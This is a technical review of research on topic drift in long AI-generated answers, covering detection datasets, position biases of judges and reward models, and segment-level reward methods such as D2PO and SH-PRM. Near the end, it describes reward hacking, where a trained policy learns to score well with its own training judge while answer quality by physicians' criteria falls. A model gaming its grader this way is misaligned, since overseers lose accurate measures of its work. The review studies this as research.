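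The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes how assessors labeled longer texts. They checked whether each sentence of a report answered one of a list of questions the report was supposed to cover. If a sentence didn't, they could mark its information as crucial but missing from the list, on topic but unnecessary, or unresponsive to the request. The "on topic but unnecessary" label is useful for studying drift, because a text that drifts gradually should contain such sentences before it becomes unresponsive. In the tariff answer, sentence 8 might be on topic but unnecessary, while sentence 11 is plainly unresponsive.

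Other recent datasets label relevance in questions and documents rather than in answers. In *MedPAIR* (2025), physician trainees and a language model followed the same instructions to rate sentences in medical exam questions as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) maps search queries to relevant passages in research papers. For *FGR-ColBERT* (2026), three annotators marked the relevant parts of documents in 140 query–document pairs. Developers could use these datasets to compare relevance scores, but not to test whether a detector finds where drift begins.

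People can also agree on how relevant a whole text is. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five annotators rated the relevance of 402 texts to a question, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.919, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So the shortage of suitable data probably isn't due to people being unable to judge relevance. They could still agree much less on the exact sentence where a gradual departure from the topic begins.

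### Planted drift and the normal rate of digression

Researchers can also create drift at a known position. They could keep the first seven sentences of a good answer, add off-task text, and count how many off-task sentences pass before the detector flags the drift. To count false alarms, they would need good answers of the same length and answers that digress and then return to the task.

Random text from another document would make the test too easy, for the same reason joined documents were easy for segmenters. *PMIScore* (2026), which scores how relevant a reply is to a conversation, draws its irrelevant replies at random from other conversations. A detector could do well on such examples and still miss the step from reservoirs to droughts. For a harder test, a model could be instructed to write off-task sentences that move towards another subject in small steps. People should still mark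 the onset afterwards, because the first planted sentence might be acceptable background.

*Drift No More?* deliberately induced a related kind of drift in conversations by giving models fixed constraints, then adding instructions that gradually came into conflict with them. Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed its word limit on the second and third turns. The experimenters knew the correct behaviour in advance, so they could measure each departure exactly, but they were measuring drift from constraints rather than from a topic.

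Human-written texts are also needed, because people digress too. SCARECROW's annotators marked Off-prompt more often than any other error in the human-written paragraphs, though less often than in the models' text. Dou and colleagues suspect that false positives are more common in this category. The first sentence of a news article is also only a loose guide to what should follow, so a good article can seem to leave its subject.

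A developer can use human answers to similar prompts to estimate the expected relevance at each position, including the usual dip for background, and then choose a drift threshold that few of those answers reach. The false-alarm rate should be set for whole answers of a given length, because false alarms accumulate across sentences. If a detector wrongly flagged each on-task sentence with a 1% chance, independently, it would flag about 11% of good 12-sentence answers and 63% of good 100-sentence answers.

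The human rate also helps interpret model results. If a detector flags 5% of human answers and 20% of a model's answers of the same length to the same prompts, the 15-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the model's extra drift than the 20%.

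## How judges and reward models read long answers

A drift detector scores each sentence, but reward training and most evaluations give a long answer a single score. That score can discourage drift only if it depends on the part of the answer that drifts. A reward model that relied mostly on the opening of the tariff answer would rate it highly, no matter how far the ending drifted.

### Long-form RewardBench

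Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 scorers on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. Some of the scorers were classifiers, which are language models with an extra output that turns a text into a number, and the others were judges. The benchmark has five tasks: open-ended questions, questions with retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning.

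Models made most of the preference labels. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote grading criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. Huang and colleagues then grouped one answer with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the top-scoring answer to all three others. In mathematics, the preferred answer had a correct solution and the rejected one didn't.

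A scorer gets a set right if it ranks the picked answer above the other three, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time (half the time in mathematics, which uses pairs). A small classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, had the best overall score at 74.9%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4. Results varied widely between tasks. The Skywork model scored 87.5% on open-ended questions but 57.3% on questions with retrieved documents.

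These percentages mostly measure agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini, not with people. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that this could make the benchmark circular. The preferred answers were also longer on average in all five tasks, so a scorer could do well partly by favouring length.

Judges did much worse when they graded each answer separately instead of choosing the best of the set. GPT-4.1's score fell from 74.6% to 53.1%. Huang and colleagues explain that judges often gave several answers the same grade, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Ties are also a problem in GRPO training. If the drifting tariff answer and every other answer in its group get an 8, all their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

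### Planting errors at known positions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a scorer's accuracy depends on where an error occurs. They took 100 prompts, none from mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 answer each one at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a true or harmless counterpart at the same point in another copy. The scorer had to prefer the clean copy.

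The test used one insertion per 1,000 tokens, or 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 insertions per prompt across the eight lengths. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, the total is 7,200. This matches the number of pairs in the test, which suggests that each pair contained a single error.

GPT-4o found errors more often at the beginning or end of an answer than in the middle. Its accuracy was relatively high for answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally fell as answers got longer. The other scorer, a Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters, was steadier across lengths but did better on errors near the end.

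Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on later text because the two texts in each training pair share a prompt and differ only after it. This could explain why the classifier would neglect the prompt, but it explains less well why it would neglect the first part of the answer. Classifiers of this kind also usually compute their score from the model's state at the last token, which may be another reason.

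GPT-4o may do worse as length increases partly because one false statement is a much smaller share of 8,000 tokens than of 1,000. Queen and Zou found that a similar effect in reading long inputs had faded, so the dip in the middle may also have faded in newer judges.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, ran a similar test on financial documents, most of them in Chinese. They planted errors such as the date 30 February, or a growth rate that contradicted a table. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. These are some of the detection scores by position, in per cent:

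| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| Average of all nine models | 7.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

On average, the advantage of being at the end of a document is clearer than the disadvantage of being in the middle. Length had a large effect on F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 fell from 40.2% to 16.7% as the documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,200.

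### The same test with off-task passages

Neither test planted a change of subject. A version for drift could keep the paired design:

1. Start with an answer that people judge to be on task throughout.
2. Choose a point and write two passages of equal length, both true and both a smooth continuation of the previous sentence. One stays on task and the other leaves it.
3. Insert each passage into its own copy, and have the scorer compare the copies.
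4. Repeat this at different positions and lengths, and record how often the scorer prefers the on-task copy.

For example, one copy of the tariff answer could have a passage added after sentence 4 on how to apply the price steps to flats that share a meter, and a second copy could have one there on how swimming pools lose water to evaporation. Comparing the second copy with a third that has no insertion would show whether the scorer rewards padding. The evaporation passage should lower the score, but a scorer that favours longer answers might raise it.

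An inserted off-task passage imitates only a brief departure from the topic. To imitate lasting drift, the experimenter could replace everything after a chosen point, but then answers that drift earlier would also contain more off-task text. To keep the amount of drift constant, the experimenter could end every answer with the same number of off-task sentences and vary how much on-task text comes before them.

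Existing tools for testing judges suggest two further safeguards. *MAWILE* (2026) pairs every planted change with the verdict it should produce and a requirement for validating it. In a drift test, people would need to confirm that the inserted passage is true and off task. *RankJudge* (2026) plants a flaw in one turn of a conversation and has the judge identify the worse conversation in the pair, the turn at fault and the kind of flaw. On one pair, all 21 judges named the right kind of flaw, but six put it in the wrong turn and four, including GPT-5.5, chose the wrong conversation. A drift test should also require the judge to identify the sentence where the answer goes off task, because the judge might choose the right copy for the wrong reason.

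### Bias towards the answer shown first

In research on judges, "position bias" usually means preferring an answer because of its place among the options. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages in *PRIMEAPE* and found that the judges favoured whichever answer came first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of paired pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o mini on 78.7%.

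Reordering the score options in a grading rubric can also change which answer ranks first. This happened on 15% to 41% of prompts in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026). Every reward model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) also showed some preference based on an option's place in a list.

Developers can reduce these biases by running the comparison in several orders and averaging the results. This doesn't help when a judge overlooks the middle of every answer, because changing the order of the answers doesn't move the text within them.

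### Stronger judges

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, LongJudgeBench, from answers that average about 9,250 tokens, and compared judges with human experts. Qwen3-Max with reference material agreed with the experts most often, 67% of the time. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 reached only 53% in its best setting.

Length alone doesn't explain these results. Chen and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into quarters by length and tested four of the stronger judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length in three datasets, but some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing.

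One of Chen and colleagues' examples is close to topic drift. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer had about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and other general matters, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 overall, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake.

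The strongest judges can now stay accurate when given a lot of text. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 chose the better of two responses about 81% of the time, regardless of the length of the accompanying context. Kev-4B, a small model, fell from 78% with 4,000 tokens of context to roughly 58% with 8,000. But these tests varied the length of the context, not of the responses, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 would detect a digression in the middle of a long answer.

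Asking a judge explicitly about relevance may help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge compared pairs of responses on how well they stayed on topic, and one of the paper's authors agreed with its verdict in 75 of 80 cases. Adding a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one of LongJudgeBench's two sets of research reports, but lowered accuracy on medical reviews.

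### Judging in segments

A judge can also grade an answer part by part. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared GPT-4o's scores for novels with readers' ratings. The rank correlation was only 0.055 when the judge read a whole book in one pass, and 0.152 when it scored each chapter and the researchers averaged the scores. Both correlations are weak, and the one-pass test covered only books short enough for the model to read at once.

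An average can also hide drift. If nine sections of an answer score 9 and the last scores 2, the average is still 8.3. An evaluation should therefore keep the score for each section.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, show that an overall rating can miss faulty sections. Reviewers rated whole chatbot answers to medical questions, then checked them section by section. The correlation between the overall accuracy rating and the share of faulty sections was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating contained at least one faulty section.

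A GPT-5 judge found 71% to 80% of the faulty sections, while individual reviewers found about 20%. This comparison favours the judge, because its own findings helped decide which sections got a second look. New runs of the judge found fewer, but still far more than individual reviewers did. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting an incorrect answer if it was of medium length, 31% if it was long and 25% if it was short.

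Splitting a long text into chunks can make error detection less accurate. Across five small models or model settings, He and colleagues got an average F1 of 30.6% with whole financial documents and 28.9% with their best method for separate chunks. Some of the planted errors were contradictions between distant passages, which no single chunk would contain. When the models searched each chunk for every type of error at once, recall rose from 28% to 38%, but precision fell from 37% to 15%.

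A judge that checks a long answer for drift one part at a time should get the prompt and a summary of the earlier text with each part, because it needs both to distinguish drift from useful background.

### Relative and absolute position

Scoring each part of an answer separately can show how scores change with position, but the shape of that curve depends on how the evaluator measures position. Absolute position is the number of sentences or tokens from the start. Relative position is the fraction of the answer completed so far, which Yang, Yoon and colleagues used when they divided summaries into fifths.

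Suppose three answers have 10, 20 and 40 sentences, and each leaves its subject for good at sentence 8. The percentage of on-task sentences in each fifth is then:

| Length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 sentences | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 sentences | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 96 | 58 | 33 | 17 | 0 |

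If answers of different lengths all change abruptly at the same sentence, averaging them by position as a fraction of answer length makes the change look like a gradual decline. A curve by sentence number would show the sudden drop. But if answers go wrong only in their closing paragraph, the relative curve shows the problem clearly and the curve by sentence number blurs it. An evaluation should report both curves.

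### When only the long answers are left

Short answers drop out of an absolute curve as it goes on. If $q_{i,t}$ is the quality of sentence $t$ in answer $i$, and $L_i$ is that answer's length in sentences, the curve's value at sentence $t$ is

$$\bar q(t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i:\,L_i \ge t} q_{i,t}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of answers with at least $t$ sentences. Any difference between long and short answers can therefore bend the curve.

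Suppose 80 of 100 answers have 10 sentences and the other 20 have 30. In one case, relevance is 0.9 throughout the short answers and 0.6 throughout the long ones. In another, it is 0.7 throughout the short answers, while the long ones average 0.95 over their first 10 sentences and 0.75 over the remaining 20.

| Case | Answers included | Sentences 1–10 | Sentences 11–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer declines | All | 0.84 | 0.60 |
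| No answer declines | Long answers only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long answers decline | All | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Long answers decline | Long answers only | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Including every answer in the curve creates a false fall of 0.24 in one case and hides a real fall of 0.20 in another. The remedy is to follow the same answers from start to finish and print $n_t$ under the curve. Planted-error tests have the same problem, because only the longest answers can contain an error 7,500 tokens in. Comparing positions among answers of the same length avoids it.

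If a sentence's position is measured relative to the length of its answer, every answer of at least five sentences can contribute to each fifth of the scale. But pooling all the sentences would give a 30-sentence answer three times the weight of a 10-sentence one, so the evaluator should average within each answer first.

### Comparing models and allowing for the scorer

If reward training makes a model's answers longer, simply comparing answers from before and after training mixes the effect of length with any other change in the model. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) addresses a similar problem when comparing models with their reasoning mode on and off. It groups prompts by the length of the answer with reasoning off, so that turning reasoning on can't affect the grouping. It also compares only pairs whose final answers have similar lengths. In that test, length accounted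 for a substantial share of the drop in precise instruction-following, but not all of it.

A drift study could do both with answers from before and after reward training. It should also report the unmatched comparison, because if training causes drift by making answers longer, matching the lengths removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Every point on the curve needs a 95% interval, and the calculation should treat each answer, not each sentence, as an independent observation. For example, if 20 long answers have 20 late sentences each and 60% of those sentences are on task, treating all 400 sentences as independent gives an interval of about ±5 percentage points. If each answer's late sentences were either all on task or all off task, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the interval would be about ±21 points. A bootstrap accounts for this by resampling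 whole answers with replacement and recalculating the curve perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results at each position gives the interval.

Some scores also change with position in the text, regardless of quality. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability of generated tokens rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20. *DiffScore* (2026) attributes this kind of trend to the growing context, since each later token has more preceding text to help predict it. A curve based on such scores could rise even if the writing did not improve.

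Comparing a model's answers with human-written ones helps separate the scorer's trend from the model's. If relevance falls from 0.82 to 0.70 in the model's answers and from 0.80 to 0.74 in the human ones, it falls 0.06 more in the model's.

Researchers can then use a scorer's detection rate on planted off-task passages to correct for what it misses. Suppose a judge flags 9% of a model's sentences as off task both at the beginning and in the middle of its answers. If it catches 90% of planted off-task sentences at the beginning but only 60% in the middle, and raises no false alarms, the true rates are 10% and 15%. The flagged rate would stay the same even though the true off-task rate is 50% higher in the middle.

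## Rewards that depend on position or score each segment

When a judge returns one score for a long answer, the training program must spread it over thousands of tokens. Two recent methods change this in opposite ways. D2PO (2025), a variant of DPO, gives late tokens less weight than early ones. SH-PRM (November 2026) scores every segment separately, so the last segment counts as much as the first.

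### Giving late tokens less weight

Shao and colleagues built D2PO on their finding that DPO changes a model's early tokens most. It multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the token's position and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t})} - \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t})}\right)$$

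They tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 and preferred 0.98. With 0.98, a token's weight halves about every 34 tokens, falling to 0.13 at token 100 and 0.00004 at token 500. Sentence 8 of the tariff answer starts roughly 180 tokens in, where the weight is about 0.03.

In the main experiments, each of three instruction-tuned models wrote five answers to every prompt. A reward model picked the best and worst, and the experimenters trained on those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (general questions) and Arena-Hard (difficult technical ones). These are the win rates in per cent, with D2PO at $\gamma = 0.98$ and the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for answer length:

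| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO | Arena-Hard: DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6 | 49.9 | 53.5 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 63.6 | 62.3 |

The paper's headline gains for D2PO, 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, are over DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1. DPO did better with a $\beta$ of 0.01. Compared with that version, D2PO scores 2.7 to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it scores 2.1 and 1.2 points higher on two models and 1.3 points lower on the third.

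Part of the remaining gain may come from a smaller $\beta$. By default, D2PO counts positions from the start of the prompt, which multiplies every weight in both answers by $\gamma$ to the power of the prompt's length. With a prompt of 100 tokens, this lowers the effective $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.013. When Shao and colleagues counted from the first token of the answer instead, D2PO still beat DPO, but by much less.

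The D2PO paper describes the method's answers as significantly shorter, which is true for Llama and Mistral, but Gemma's AlpacaEval answers were longer than under DPO with the same $\beta$ (1,950 characters versus 1,737). On Arena-Hard, the three models' answers averaged 518 to 724 tokens. The second half of Mistral's average 546-token answer would have only 0.4% of the total weight, so a model can apparently improve with almost no direct training on the second half of its answers. Human raters also preferred D2PO to DPO on Gemma, with win rates of 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard, counting ties as half a win.

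One explanation is that a better opening leads to a better answer. Another is that the preference pairs contain little information about endings, so ignoring the endings does little harm. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also finds the signal mainly in the early part of an answer, and repeats its tests on human-written answers in case the pattern came from machine generation. But if a reward model's scores depend little on how an answer ends, the signal in the pairs it picks will appear concentrated near the start even when the endings differ greatly in quality.

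Neither explanation suggests that D2PO would prevent drift in a long document. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer begin with the same seven sentences about tariffs, and only the rejected one then moves on to droughts. The shared sentences cancel out of the loss, and every remaining term has a weight of 0.03 or less, so this pair would have almost no effect on training, even though pairs like it isolate drift most cleanly.

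The theory behind D2PO also suggests that the cost rises with length. Shao and colleagues bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one when every token's reward counts fully. For an answer of $H$ tokens and a maximum reward of $R$ per token, the part of the bound that comes from undervaluing later rewards is

$$2\left(H - \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\right)R$$

No policy can fall short by more than $2HR$. At $\gamma = 0.98$, this part of the bound alone is 36% of that maximum for 50 tokens, 90% for 500 and 99% for 5,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a long document.

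Shao and colleagues also tried giving later tokens more weight, with $\gamma$ at 1.01 and 1.02, and the results were generally worse than DPO's. But these settings are extreme in a long answer. At 1.01, token 500 has about 145 times the weight of the first token, so the results are weak evidence about a modest emphasis on late text. They also tested a power-law decay, which leaves distant tokens more weight than exponential decay does. Gemma trained with it scored 71.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 66.4 with exponential decay, though it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 and wrote longer answers. A developer who wanted some decay in a long report could choose $\gamma$ to suit its length. For example, halving the weight every 2,000 tokens requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.99965.

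### Scoring each segment

SH-PRM, or short-horizon process reward method, comes from Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*. It trains a model to write reports one segment at a time:

1. Give the model the question, an outline, the title of the next section and the text of the earlier sections.
2. Sample eight candidates for that section.
3. Have a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each candidate from 0 to 5 for adherence to the section's title, coherence with the earlier text and relevance to the question.
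4. Average the three scores and compare the candidates with one another.

SH-PRM uses the GRPO advantage, but compares candidates for a single segment instead of whole answers:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the average score of candidate $i$ for segment $k$, $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. All eight candidates follow the same text, so the quality of the earlier sections can't give one candidate an advantage over another.

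Suppose a report's three segments score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the last score low because that segment drifts. Suppose also that the average score at each position is 0.6. An outcome reward equal to the mean of the three scores would be 0.63, which is 0.03 above average, so training would mildly reinforce all three segments, including the drifting one. With segment rewards, the differences from the average are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, so training reinforces the first two segments and discourages the third.

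However, the segments that Xu and colleagues call paragraphs average about 1,480 tokens. The whole tariff answer would fit easily in one segment and get a single score for each criterion, so SH-PRM would treat its good and bad sentences alike.

They trained three models and tested them on DeepResearch Bench, which asks for multi-chapter reports. Every model received the same reference documents. These are the overall scores out of 100:

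| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of eight answers, without training | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| Outcome reward | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| Segment reward with one overall score | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| SH-PRM | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

On Qwen3-32B, SH-PRM raised the score from 35.85 to 38.84. The outcome reward, which used the same training algorithm, reached 36.03, which is 2.81 points below SH-PRM. Most of that difference seems to come from the scoring criteria. Giving each segment one overall score beat the outcome reward by only 0.45 points, and replacing that score with the three separate scores added another 2.36. On the two smaller models, scoring by segment and using separate scores contributed more equally.

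Another control, which Xu and colleagues call Vanilla PRM, scores segments with the same criteria but gives every segment the sum of the scores. On Qwen3-8B, the only model they tested it on, it scored 34.16, between the outcome reward's 33.42 and SH-PRM's 35.61. They gave this control larger groups and concluded that noise alone could not explain why it scored below SH-PRM. Larger groups would offset the extra noise if segment scores varied independently. But the noise grows faster when segments in the same output tend to be good or bad together, as Xu and colleagues say they often are, so the control doesn't fully rule out noise as the explanation.

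Removing the relevance score hurt Qwen3-32B most, lowering its result to 35.03, below that of the untrained model. Removing coherence lowered it to 36.04, and removing adherence lowered it to 36.36. On Qwen3-8B, six segments did best, with 36.95, while eight and ten scored 33.20 and 33.58, about the same as an outcome reward. Developers therefore can't assume that ever smaller segments will catch drift better.

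Three annotators ranked reports from the SH-PRM-trained, outcome-trained and untrained models on 100 questions. SH-PRM beat the outcome reward in 56% of comparisons and the untrained model in 60%. The published mean ranks of 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72 suggest a bigger lead, but at least one is wrong, because mean ranks for three models must add up to 6 and these add up to 6.97. The win rates imply 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around the 56% is about ±6 to ±10 points, depending on how closely the annotators agreed, so the human preference for SH-PRM over an outcome reward is modest and uncertain.

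### When the same judge trains and grades

Gemini 2.5 Flash both supplied the training rewards and graded the final reports. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in the judge affects every method equally. But a model that gets more detailed feedback from Gemini may also learn to match Gemini's scoring preferences more closely, which would favour SH-PRM.

They checked this with a judge from the Qwen family, on Qwen3-8B only. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the differences shrank:

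| Judge | No further training | Outcome reward | SH-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.49 | 33.42 | 35.61 |
| Qwen-A30B | 33.95 | 35.01 | 36.20 |

SH-PRM's lead over the outcome reward fell from 2.19 points to 1.19, and its gain over the untrained model fell from 6.12 to 2.25. The benchmark's insight score rose by nearly 7 points under Gemini but not at all under Qwen. The 32-billion-parameter result, the most impressive of the three, was not checked this way.

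*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well with that particular training judge. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, because it shifts all of that judge's scores equally. In the table above, Gemini's score relative to Qwen's rose by 2.9 points with the outcome reward and by 3.9 with SH-PRM. These increases don't prove hacking, because the two judges may use the scale differently, but they are a reason to prefer the smaller estimate of the gain.

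The effect can be much larger. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two judges' scores for answers to medical questions from a model trained on rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria. Under a judge from the same family as the training reward, coverage rose 17.7 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell 8.2. Under an outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coverage rose only 5.5 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell 28.1. The related judge passed answers that the outside judge failed on 27.5% of the physicians' point-earning criteria for the untrained model, and on 44% to 46% for the trained model.

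The same caution applies to *LongWriter-Zero*, whose reinforcement-trained models did well on Arena-Write. Its writing reward model is Qwen2.5-72B further trained on human preferences, and Qwen2.5-72B is also the judge on Arena-Write.

### Which rewards a segment can safely ignore

Xu and colleagues justify SH-PRM by splitting an outcome reward into parts. With an outcome reward, segment $k$ gets credit for its own reward, $r_k$, and for the rewards of all the other segments, which they call interference. SH-PRM keeps only $r_k$. Dropping the other rewards is justified for the segments before $k$ but not for those after it.

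A policy gradient, the basis of all these methods, changes the probability of each choice in proportion to the reward that follows. Let $s_k$ be the text before segment $k$, let $a_k$ be the segment the model writes, and let $c$ be the reward from earlier segments. Once $s_k$ is fixed, so is $c$, and its average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\big] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_k) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

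The earlier reward can safely be dropped because it adds noise but doesn't push training in any direction on average. This follows from the fact that the probabilities of all possible segments add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters.

This proof doesn't work for later rewards, because they depend on $a_k$. Suppose a model can open its tariff report in two ways. A sweeping introduction on water and the planet scores 0.9, but it leads the next two segments away from tariffs, and they score 0.5 each, for a total of 1.9. A plain introduction scores 0.8, and the next two segments also score 0.8 each, for a total of 2.4. The sweeping introduction earns more if each segment is rewarded only for its own score, but the plain one earns more if the reward includes later segments.

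Sentence 7 of the tariff answer poses the same problem on a smaller scale. It is good advice and deserves a full score, but it ends on reservoirs, which makes sentence 8 more likely to turn to droughts. Local scores can penalise sentence 8 but can't discourage the earlier choices that lead to it.

Xu and colleagues respond that the coherence score makes the local reward account for links between segments. However, the score only checks a segment against the text before it. If that text has already drifted, the coherence score rewards staying on the new subject, and only the adherence and relevance scores reward returning to the original one.

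The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is reward-to-go, which credits each choice with its own reward and all later ones. In the report that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards-to-go are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. Subtracting the corresponding averages of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 gives advantages of +0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The middle segment is now also penalized, which is right only if it led into the drift, and only many samples can show whether it did.

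Reward-to-go is noisier than SH-PRM because early segments also get credit or blame for what happens later. But the last segment has no later rewards, so its training signal is the same under both methods. This makes reward-to-go attractive for reducing drift, since it penalises a bad ending as directly as SH-PRM does and can also correct the earlier choices that led to it. A developer could reduce the noise by giving distant rewards less weight.

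The experiments on SH-PRM don't show how much dropping later rewards hurts performance. Vanilla PRM includes them and did worse than SH-PRM, but it also includes the earlier rewards, which only add noise. A comparison with reward-to-go using the same criteria would settle this, but the experiments don't include one.

The training data would also make much of the harm hard to detect. Each example starts from reference text for all the previous sections, much as teacher forcing does for tokens. A mistake the model makes in one section therefore can't cause mistakes in later ones, and the model gets no practice in returning to the subject after its own drift. The outline also limits how far one section can lead the next off topic, but many long answers have no outline.

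### The case for an outcome reward

An outcome reward avoids this problem because it includes everything that follows from an early choice. It also gives more local credit than it seems to, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. When several answers in a GRPO group begin with the same tokens, the combined effect on those tokens is the same as if each token had received the average final reward of the answers that share it. The proof assumes a token-level loss and one update per batch.

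The four tariff answers in the group have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the answers that earned 0.7 and 0.3 open with the same words, the average for those words is 0.5 and their advantage is −0.45. Training discourages this opening because it tends to lead to low rewards, even though one of the two answers was above average. SH-PRM drops this information about how an opening tends to turn out.

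The method depends on comparing answers that share an opening. Sullivan and Koller trained a small model on mathematics with groups of six answers, and only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings. The shared part grew during training. Essays probably overlap much less, since two answers about tariffs may differ after a few words. Few groups would then contain several answers with the same first seven sentences and different continuations, which the method needs in order to penalise a turn to droughts.

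Developers could make that comparison by pausing at sentence 7, sampling several complete endings and scoring the finished answers. This would keep SH-PRM's shared starting point and count later consequences, but it would require generating many more endings.

Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in how GRPO implicitly assigns credit. The more answers share an opening, the more strongly training raises or lowers that opening's probability. If an opening leads to one excellent answer and several bad ones, the model may stop producing it before learning to use it well. Dividing each token's loss by the number of answers that share it improved 15 of 20 results on mathematics benchmarks.

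Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, make the practical case for outcome rewards, using agents that write and run code over dozens of turns. The "drift" in their title is a change in the model's behaviour during training, not a change of subject. In their setting, a task earns 1 if the result passes every test and 0 otherwise. A group teaches the model something only if it contains both successes and failures, and the probability of that is

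$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

for a success rate $p$ and a group of $n$ attempts. With a 5% success rate, it is 34% for groups of 8 and 81% for groups of 32. Pu and colleagues argue that developers turn to denser rewards because their groups are too small, and that partial credit has errors of its own, since it can reward progress along a path that never solves the task.

Their training raised Qwen3-14B's average success rate on the main test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, from 32.4% to 83.2%. In separate runs, cutting the group from 32 attempts to 8 lowered the success rate by 16.4 points, and replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed lowered it by 1.8. With only one run per variant, the 1.8-point drop could be due to chance. The share of tests passed is also a single score given at the end, so the experiment compares two outcome rewards and doesn't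 test segment rewards.

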